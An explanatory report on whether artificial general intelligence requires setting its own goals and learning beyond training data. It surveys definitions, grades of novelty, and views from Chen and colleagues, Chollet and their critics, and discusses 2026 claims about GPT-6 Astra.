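# Whether General Intelligence in AI Requires Setting Its Own Goals and Learning Beyond Its Training Data

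## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that is competent across many kinds of task. Narrow competence, by contrast, means performing well only at the kinds of task a system's makers built or trained it for, as with a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term AGI caught on around 2000 among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to mastering single games. A system can be general without being skilled, or skilled without being general. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser gives the pocket calculator as an example of superhuman ability without breadth, and describes the first large language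 models (systems trained to continue a text) as broad but barely articulate.

The best systems of late 2026 rank high enough on both scales that OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said in September that AGI had arrived. Neither man defined the term, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Researchers still disagree about whether breadth and skill are enough for general intelligence. Some hold that a system must also learn things its training did not cover, or choose its own goals, or cope in physical places it has never been.

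One model's results show why people disagree. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 94 minutes to produce the first machine-checked proof of Agata Smoktunowicz's 2006 theorem about how fast certain layered algebraic systems can grow. *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the published route did not work and Astra invented another. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test from the same month, in which a benchmarking firm gave Astra and eight other models control of a simulated humanoid robot. Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts and a perfect record on the toy piano. But in rooms they had not seen before, the nine models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

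A robot can sometimes succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes a real humanoid, run by the earlier GPT-6 Astra, that threw out spoiled milk and fetched medicine from a drawer in a laboratory kitchen new to it, though these were only two chores in one room. Whether such a mixed record counts against the model's intelligence, or only against the robot's physical abilities, depends on what "general intelligence" requires.

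### How a model is made and put to work

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Predicting the next word is a narrow objective, but doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world.

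In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as proofs, programs or conversations. An automatic checker or a measure of human preference scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. So a 2026 model has trained on many practice tasks as well as internet text, and its developers decided what counted as success for each task.

A model's weights are normally fixed at release. The model can still adapt to material in its input, such as a manual pasted into the conversation. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the session. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after release, without losing earlier abilities. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* lists continual learning among the capabilities that critics most often say larger models alone will not provide.

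A bare model only produces output. To act, it needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Claims about what "the model" can do are therefore usually about a model and a harness together. In the humanoid test, each model practised a task five times with its weights unchanged, and only the notes and code it had written carried over to the scored attempts. The harness can matter as much as the model. The robot in the laboratory kitchen had five ready-made skills, including grasping and opening drawers, and a laptop worked out the arm movements, whereas the models in the simulated test had to write their own control code. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to both AGI Society and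 Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### Four grades of novelty

A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training examples came from, and how often each situation occurs. A task is out-of-distribution if it would rarely or never come up in that range. Tasks can be out-of-distribution to different degrees, and four grades cover most of the arguments. Suppose a household robot has trained on clearing tables, rinsing dishes and loading dishwashers in several hundred kitchens.

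The mildest kind of novelty is a new instance of a familiar task, such as when a robot does the same job in a kitchen it has never entered. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) calls success here instance-level generalisation, because only the examples are new. Even this is hard for robots. In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes it as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity, because every home has different objects in different places. Figure, another robot maker, trained humanoids to tidy, fold towels and make beds, then sent them to 30 homes where they had not been trained. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, they completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not first trained on the company's recordings of human behaviour.

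The next case is a new combination of known parts. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), Mitchell imagines a dog that wanders over and licks the dishes while a robot is loading them. The robot in the running example can rinse and load, but it has never had to stop loading and go back to rinsing. Researchers use miniature languages to study the ability to handle new combinations, which is called compositional generalisation. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a model trains on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" and is tested on "jump twice and turn left". The training data contain every word and every rule for joining words, but the experimenters make sure that they contain none of the combinations in the test.

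A new task is a bigger step than a new instance of a familiar one. If someone asks the robot to make coffee, it has an instruction but no coffee-making examples to draw on. It might still succeed through transfer, which means using what it learned on some tasks to do better on a different one. In the "coffee test", an old proposal often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. This tests a new task only if the machine has not practised making coffee. If a company had trained its robots to make coffee in ten thousand homes, the same test would measure only how they handle new instances of a familiar task.

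In a new domain, almost nothing is familiar. For example, the robot might have to find out why a car in a garage will not start. The objects, the movements and the signs of success all differ from those in its training.

Experimenters can build an exact scale of this kind when they control all the training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) does this with strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes NCCY and then CCYN. The tests start with operations from the training data, then move to new combinations of them, sequences only partly covered by training, and finally operations absent from training. All the tests stay within this one small domain.

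Outside the laboratory, the line between a new task and a new combination of familiar parts is blurry, because it depends on how finely one divides the task. Making coffee is a new task if the units are whole chores, but a new combination if the units are grasping, pouring and pressing a button. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of generalisation tests for language systems, acknowledges that compositional generalisation is hard to pin down empirically. This difficulty weakens the common complaint that language models "merely recombine" what was in their data. If the parts are small enough, every proof by a human mathematician is also a recombination, so the complaint has force only if the critic specifies which parts are being recombined and how far the new arrangement is from the old ones.

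Learning beyond the training data also has a limit. The "no free lunch" theorems in learning theory show that all learning methods do equally well when performance is averaged evenly over every possible relation between inputs and correct answers. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim to general learning assumes some structured distribution of tasks, stated or not. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the same result to argue against definitions that claim true generality. The mathematics is sound but rules out less than it seems to, because the average includes countless imaginary worlds in which past experience is no guide to anything, and people would fail in those too. "Learning beyond the training data" therefore has to mean learning new things in a world that shares some regularities with the one the data came from. It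 is fair to ask anyone who uses the phrase how much the two may share.

Outsiders can rarely tell which grade of novelty a frontier model has met, because companies seldom publish what went into pretraining, and even more rarely the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Mitchell objects to giving machines the bar exam because a pass does not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. A human proof of the 2006 theorem had been in print for twenty years, so Astra's training text may well have contained it. However, no machine-checked version existed, and Astra's argument departed from the published one. Astra's proof could be a new instance of a much-practised task, turning proofs into checkable code, or a new combination of known lemmas, and nobody without the training records can say which. Novelty is easier to establish for open problems,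 because no training text could have contained solutions that nobody had found. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents ten results that each solve, or substantially advance, a long-standing open problem. It remains unclear how closely these problems resembled ones already solved.

### Pursuing, inferring and setting goals

Discussions of AI agents tend to treat forming, understanding and achieving goals as one ability. For example, *Defining AI Agents*, a survey by Lassiter and Bent (2026), treats goal-directed behaviour as a single dimension, the ability to "form, understand, and achieve objectives". Answering this report's question requires considering the three abilities separately.

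Goal pursuit is working toward a goal that someone else has stated. One instruction in the humanoid test was "Put all the laundry from the chair into the washing machine", and a robot that did this would be pursuing a goal in this sense, however many decisions it made on the way. The companies' own definitions of an agent describe goal pursuit, with no mention of control over which task to do. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which emphasizes the model's control over how it accomplishes a task.

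Goal inference is working out an unstated goal that the environment's designer has fixed. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the designer counts as winning. The example of the dog in the kitchen calls for something similar, because the robot has to realise that whoever asked for a loaded dishwasher wanted clean dishes.

Goal-setting means choosing a goal when nobody has assigned one. A mathematician does this when she finishes a doctorate and decides to spend the next ten years on prime numbers rather than fluid flow. A colleague who chose differently would not have made a mistake. Goal-setting is different from choosing steps toward an assigned goal. In the laboratory kitchen, the researchers told Astra, in effect, that it was a kitchen robot and should explore the room. Astra chose where to look, but the researchers had set the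 goal of exploring.

### Three meanings of "requires"

People who say that general intelligence requires some ability can mean three things, and they often move between them without notice.

People who say general intelligence requires an ability may mean that it does so by definition, so the term does not apply without that ability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this kind of claim in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where he writes that real-world flexibility has historically been central to the term's meaning. A history of the term's use could refute this claim, as could a clear case of general intelligence that lacks the supposed requirement, but a benchmark score could not.

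Or they may mean that a system needs the ability in order to become generally intelligent. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists problems whose solution any plausible AGI "would presuppose", including out-of-distribution generalisation, continual learning and goal inference. A working system that managed without solving one of these problems would disprove the claim if it is a forecast about engineering, but not if "presuppose" expresses a definition.

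The remaining sense concerns evidence. Without the ability, observers cannot tell whether a system is general or thoroughly prepared. Mitchell's point about exams is an example, as is an argument reported by IEEE that people still formulate the problem and prepare the data for current systems, so it is unclear how much of the intelligence in a solution was theirs. This kind of requirement depends on what observers know. If a company opened its full training records to inspection, surprise tests would matter less as evidence, but the definition of general intelligence would not change.

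One fact can therefore settle one reading of the question without settling another. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California San Diego, four scholars there, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, answer the objection that language models have no body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who for much of his life dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The example answers the definitional claim, since nobody doubts that Hawking was generally intelligent. But it does not answer the claim about means, because Hawking had two decades of ordinary movement before his illness, and someone who thinks that a mind must first learn through a body can accept the example.

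OpenAI's ten mathematical results also bear differently on each reading. The company describes testing its models on open research problems, so the questions came from people. The results count heavily against the idea that a system needs its own goals to produce original mathematics. They don't count against the view that choosing one's own questions is part of general intelligence, even if every proof is correct. The proofs are also not enough evidence to tell whether the same models would have found a question worth asking.

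### The main views

Chen and his colleagues hold that broad competence at a good human level is enough for general intelligence, and that intelligence requires neither a body nor autonomy. A second camp uses the AI researcher François Chollet's formal definition and judges general intelligence by how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. Others hold that a system that pursues only other people's goals lacks something essential, however well it pursues them. Those who favour the coffee test want a general intelligence to manage in unfamiliar physical places as well as at a keyboard. Some reject the term altogether. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, some of which interfere with each other.

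## The view that broad competence is enough

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) set out this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February. They judge machines by no stricter standard than people use to judge one another's intelligence.

### The argument from breadth and depth

They begin with a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then divide this into breadth, meaning ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. To show how much of each is enough, they point out that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly does not. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosophy news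 report that quotes much of the commentary, notes that they regard any exact threshold as arbitrary. They think we can recognise the clear cases without one.

Since people set the standard, nothing that people lack can be a requirement. According to Johnson, the four authors rule out three requirements for this reason: perfection, because experts make mistakes in their own fields; mastery of every domain, because nobody has it; and superhuman ability. The authors also say that a general intelligence need not work the way a human mind does, since the brain is only one way of building a mind.

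We infer that other people understand things from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and the authors want to judge machines the same way. They present their conclusion as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. No single test decides the matter, so they sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty.

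The lowest tier is named after the Turing test, in which a judge has a typed conversation and guesses whether the other party is human. It covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third for general intelligence, because almost no human would pass it. The evidence is stronger now, because models have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

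### An earlier version of the claim

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when models were much weaker. In it, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, compared the models of the day to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but we now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for many different purposes.

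They found generality in the range of topics the models could discuss, tasks they could do, languages they could use and inputs they could take, such as images and sound. But they put most weight on what they called instructability, a language model's ability to attempt a task that someone has only just described to it, through in-context learning. Earlier systems, even those that did several tasks, did only the ones that engineers had foreseen and collected data for. Their example is a made-up word, "equiantonyms", for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". A model that has never seen the word has to find such pairs from the definition alone.

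Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and that have a measurable result. They also admitted that the models invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong. By Chen's definition, those models had breadth but not enough depth, so someone who denies that the chatbots of 2023 were generally intelligent can still accept the 2026 essay's argument.

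In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. On this view, a system that masters language gains the means to do everything else general intelligence requires. But people with brain damage can lose the use of words and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

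If the claim is right, skill with language should carry over to tasks far from text. It has carried over very well to mathematics and programming, which people also do in symbols. The models' trouble with dishes and laundry in the humanoid robot test suggests that it carries over less well to physical work. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to campaign for AGI, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra only does faster what he could do by himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first of these criticisms counts in the model's favor by Chen's standard, under which matching a human expert across many fields is more than enough.

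### What behaviour can show

Both essays infer intelligence from what systems do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to this in the discussion at Daily Nous, using the example of a table that lists every possible typed conversation and supplies a suitable reply at each point. The table would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Although it would have to be larger than the visible universe, Maudlin's argument only requires that it be possible in principle. If an unintelligent thing could produce the behaviour, then intelligence cannot simply consist in the behaviour.

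This works against anyone who defines intelligence as behaviour. It has less force against an inference to the best explanation, because a table that cannot exist does not explain what a real model did. Maudlin's other point is more damaging to that inference, which has to take into account everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. You can identify fruit in a grocer's shop at a glance, unless you know that some of it may be convincing imitations. Mitchell's objection to the bar exam rests on the same reasoning, since a pass means less when the candidate may have trained on the answers. Chen and his colleagues are right to want one standard of proof for people and machines, but meeting it takes different evidence in the two cases.

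In their reply to the commentary, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro gave an example of similar answers produced by different processes. In a study they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. This is a good reason to distrust tests that record only the final answer, but a weaker reason to distrust all behavioural tests, since the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour. Marcus and his co-authors also argue that models can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but the workplace studies they cite for this date from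 2023.

The philosopher Edward Feser argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that no amount of such evidence could settle the matter. He says the commentary's definition is circular if "cognitive" only means "requiring intelligence", and too broad because a good simulation of intelligence would satisfy it, much as fool's gold would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellow metal. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, join them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that a computer cannot do this because it responds only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings. He compares it to a stage magician, whose method tells us that the trick is not magic, however good it is.

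Chen and his colleagues can avoid the circularity by dropping the word "cognitive" and listing the tasks, as they partly do already. The objection that AI only simulates intelligence is harder to answer, but it assumes a lot. We fully understand how a conjuring trick works, but Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that researchers have no detailed account of how language models acquired their abilities. Like computers, neurons respond only to physical signals, so Feser needs a further argument that brains can grasp meaning and computers cannot. He offers one in his book *Immortal Souls*, but readers who reject its picture of the mind have little reason to accept the comparison with magic.

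A different objection concerns how companies build these systems. Functionalism is the view that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made of. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that AI developers have turned this view into a design goal. They train models to produce language that looks as if a thinking person wrote it. We should therefore expect such language whether or not a model thinks, and it is circular to treat that language as evidence of thought.

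The functionalist answer is to use better tests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divide criticisms of AI into two kinds. The first is that a system must pass a test and also be built in a certain way. They reject this, arguing that a good test should be sufficient and a bad one should be amended. The second is a prediction that a certain design will never pass, which is wrong if it does. They recommend questions that cannot be answered from memory and so require generalisation, like those teachers use to check whether students have understood.

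This answer works for some tasks but not others. A model can't merely appear to produce a valid proof if a separate program checks every step. Salvaggio grants something similar for software, since code either runs or does not. His objection still applies where the result has no independent check, as in consoling a lonely person or writing about police violence, because readers may supply the understanding themselves. Chen's expert tier includes both kinds of evidence, and Salvaggio's objection is weaker against Olympiad medals than against "competent creative reasoning".

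### Replies on agency, bodies and slow learning

Chen and his colleagues concede that current models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. But they deny that general intelligence requires this autonomy. They say the Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent if it answered questions accurately, even if it never spoke unless asked. They add that we tend to confuse intelligence with autonomy because people have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence.

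The oracle shows that something can be very clever without initiative, but it is less clear that the oracle has *general* intelligence. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Will Conner put forward the rival idea that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals when it meets new situations, and complained that the commentary hardly argues against it. This is a problem for the commentary under its own definition, because deciding what is worth doing looks like one of the cognitive tasks that humans perform. A defender could reply that "almost all" leaves room for an exception, but would then need to explain why this exception is small. Conner also goes too far when he says that, if the rival idea is right, language models could never be generally intelligent even in principle, because that does not follow from their lacking goals today.

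The authors reply in the same way to the objection that AI lacks a body. People would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and they would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat, so requiring a body only of machines is a bias in favour of humans. Daniel Story, another participant in the discussion, noticed a tension between this reply and the authors' own standard, which is also human-centred. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, and that includes controlling a body.

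They might answer that movement is not a cognitive task, but that is hard to defend. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, count grasping with five fingers and picking out objects in a cluttered scene among the abilities that require intelligence, and engineers have found such abilities very hard to reproduce. The example of the alien on the radio shows that a being can be intelligent without moving, but not that general competence excludes skill in directing a body when one is available.

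The third complaint is that language models learn slowly, since they need vast amounts of text while children pick up a concept from a few examples. The commentary answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi thinks this misses the scale of the difference. An infant learns a language from so much less than the billions of words a model consumes that, in her view, the infant must be recognising patterns while the model relies on the sheer quantity of text.

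The chess example correctly shows that the speed of past learning does not change how good a player is now, but it concerns a single skill that both players already have. If the two masters took up a new game, we would expect the quick learner to be ahead within a month, and generality has a lot to do with learning new tasks. In-context learning, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already made the centre of their case, would have been a better reply. A model that needed a huge amount of text to learn English may need only a paragraph to learn the rules of an invented word game. This reply is also limited, because the model does not retain what it learned after the session ends.

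The commentary treats errors much as it treats slowness. Models make things up, but people have false memories and perceptual illusions and are often sure of them. Freschi objects that models make different kinds of mistakes from ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, but they argue that an odd failure does not by itself show a lack of general intelligence, because they expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman ability with blunders few people would make. They are just as cautious about success. An IQ score may go along with wider abilities in people, but that does not justify assuming the same of a machine.

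### Measuring breadth

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to measure general intelligence as breadth and depth of ability. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. The ten categories, each worth ten points out of a hundred, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed.

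On this scale GPT-4, the leading model when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage. That category tests whether a system retains new information across sessions, which fixed weights prevent. GPT-5 got four points out of ten for retrieval, where invented facts lower the score. Storage was its weakest category, but storage and retrieval together account for only 16 of the 43 points it lost. Vision, working memory and speed account for most of the rest.

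Those scores describe a model more than a year older than Astra, so they are a poor guide to how the best systems of late 2026 would do. The scoring method still matters, because it prevents strength in one area from making up for absence in another. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses its strengths to cover a profound weakness. For instance, a long input window can stand in for memory if someone pastes in the notes from every earlier session. *a bad definition of agi*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, replies that an AGI might well work around its weaknesses, so it would be wrong to expect every AGI to score 100%. People also work around the limits of their memory, for example by keeping a diary.

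Comparison with humans doesn't clearly settle whether general intelligence requires memory either. David Duffy, another contributor at Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories, and doubts that such a deficit removes general intelligence. Most of us would agree about the patients, but they had spent decades learning and remembering before the illness. A society in which everyone had the condition from birth would make little progress.

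A deeper problem with any total of this kind, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, is that goals and environments differ in so many ways that no method of weighting them is uniquely correct. For every scoring system, another that is about equally plausible would give a different result. The ten-category test, for example, weights its categories equally, but leaving out both memory categories would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 66%, and doubling the weight of memory storage would lower it to 52%. These changes are modest, and GPT-5 still scores higher than GPT-4 under either of them. But the ten separate scores are more informative than the total, which doesn't show whether a general intelligence could do without a missing ability.

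### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI trained Astra on, and Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

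Neither man defined AGI in September, but both had been more specific earlier in the year, when they described different things. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Brockman as saying that he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building a company like Nvidia. In September, according to Mondaq's *Special Edition*, Brockman conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and not a single threshold.

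OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this definition builds in a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. The definition is also stricter than the one in the Nature commentary by Chen and his colleagues, because it requires autonomy and requires machines to outperform people rather than only match them. A model could therefore meet the commentary's standard for general intelligence but not OpenAI's.

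Brockman pointed to Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales replied that the games measure one part of intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for general intelligence because it is general. He also predicted that Astra would fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do, and offered to eat his hat if it did not. Rebecca Johnson said that a high score can show strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category.

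Her point is sound for any one benchmark but weaker against Chen's argument, which relies on many kinds of evidence together and does not claim that there is a sharp boundary to cross. Walsh's example of the eight-year-old has a similar weakness. He is probably right that someone could find such a failure, but if general intelligence required success at everything a child can do, many adults with particular disabilities would lack it.

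Astra's other results vary widely. AGI Society lists scores that OpenAI reported, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The OSWorld score is more relevant to Brockman's earlier standard, which concerned computer tasks, but a percentage on a hard test means little unless we know how people score on it. The society also cautions against crediting Astra with abilities spread over several systems, since a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluid flow and Astra only helped to verify it.

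In November Ethan Mollick applied a standard close to Brockman's to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the device, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six playable games. Mollick still called it only "almost" AGI, because it remained well below human level at some important part of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, so his verdict would have been harsher under a wider one.

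### The ten-task bet

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to set a standard in advance. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Brundage expected AI to reach eight by the end of 2027, and Marcus bet against it. If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it fails, Brundage will give $20,000.

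Four of the tasks require an AI to do what ordinary adults might do: follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate obituaries, and learn almost any new video game within hours. Two others, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of reliable code, require professional skill. The last four are at the limit of human ability and involve writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The pair left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet would not depend on advances in hardware.

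The scoring makes this a much harder standard than Chen's. A system that did all the ordinary and professional tasks perfectly would have six points, so it would still need two of the four exceptional ones. Hardly any human could pass. The bet is lenient in another way, because the judges may count a task as feasible if adapting a system to it would take about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage say that people also need training before they write screenplays. But the more a team tailors a system to each task, the weaker its success is as evidence of generality.

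Marcus cited the ten tasks in reply to Huang in September 2026. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by this standard AI had "absolutely" not achieved AGI. As an example, Halperin said that GPT-5.6 had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but only after he had supervised it for three hours. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but it concerns an earlier model and a task that is not among the ten.

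The mathematical task looks closest to success. It requires work like Astra's machine-checked proof of the 2006 theorem, but the amended rules demand 20 successes out of 20 on papers from different areas of mathematics. The literary tasks depend on the judges' taste, and the judges may take months to decide after the deadline at the end of 2027.

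## The view that general intelligence is efficient learning of new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that intelligence is the efficiency of learning, and that skill is only its result. On this account, if two chess players start with the same knowledge and end up equally good, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent. Chen and his colleagues disagree, holding that slow learning does not count against intelligence.

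### How developers can buy skill

Playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing the game. A good player must have learned it, using abilities that are useful for other things too. Chollet points out that this inference fails for machines, because their makers can "buy" skill without making the machine better at anything else.

One way to make a program good at a task is to build in knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a fixed program for searching through possible moves. Its designers had done the learning, and neither the program nor their method of building it was much use outside similar board games. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but only because its author had worked out how to solve them and coded the method. Chollet says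 such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that carry a mathematical proof.

Developers can also give a system skill by adding data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could play as well as anyone, but extra examples would never make it better at handling a situation unlike all of them. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players in a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

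In 2019 Chollet thought that neural networks were much like the program with the store of moves. The comparison fits today's language models less well, since they can follow the rules of a newly invented word game. But his reason for distrusting skill alone as a measure of intelligence doesn't depend on that comparison. He wants tests made of tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. He includes developers because of programs like ANALOGY, whose author had seen the test puzzles even though the program had not been given them beforehand. Chollet designed a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to meet both conditions.

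### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some scope of tasks, taking account of what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. To put numbers on these, he uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. The "solution" to a task is the shortest program that performs it well enough. In simplified form, the definition is:

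$$I = \text{average over all tasks } T \text{ in the scope of } \left[\, V_T \times \frac{G_T}{P_T + E_T} \,\right]$$

- *I* is the system's intelligence over that scope.
- *T* is a task. The scope contains the tasks that the system can learn to do well enough and that the person measuring cares about.
- *V* is the value which that person places on reaching the required level of skill.
- *G*, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of the solution still missing when one already has the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. It lies between 0 and 1.
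- *P*, the priors, is the fraction of the solution that the starting state supplies. It also lies between 0 and 1.
- *E*, the experience, is the new and relevant information that the system receives in training, divided by the length of the solution. It can be greater than 1, because the same information counts again if the system failed to absorb it the first time.

The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, so a system that reaches the required skill only half the time gets about half the credit.

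Chollet illustrates the idea behind *G*, the least familiar of these quantities, with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 has the label "false" and the point 0.15 has the label "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly. That program is longer than the rule, so the shortest program that fits the training data is not always the best one for new points.

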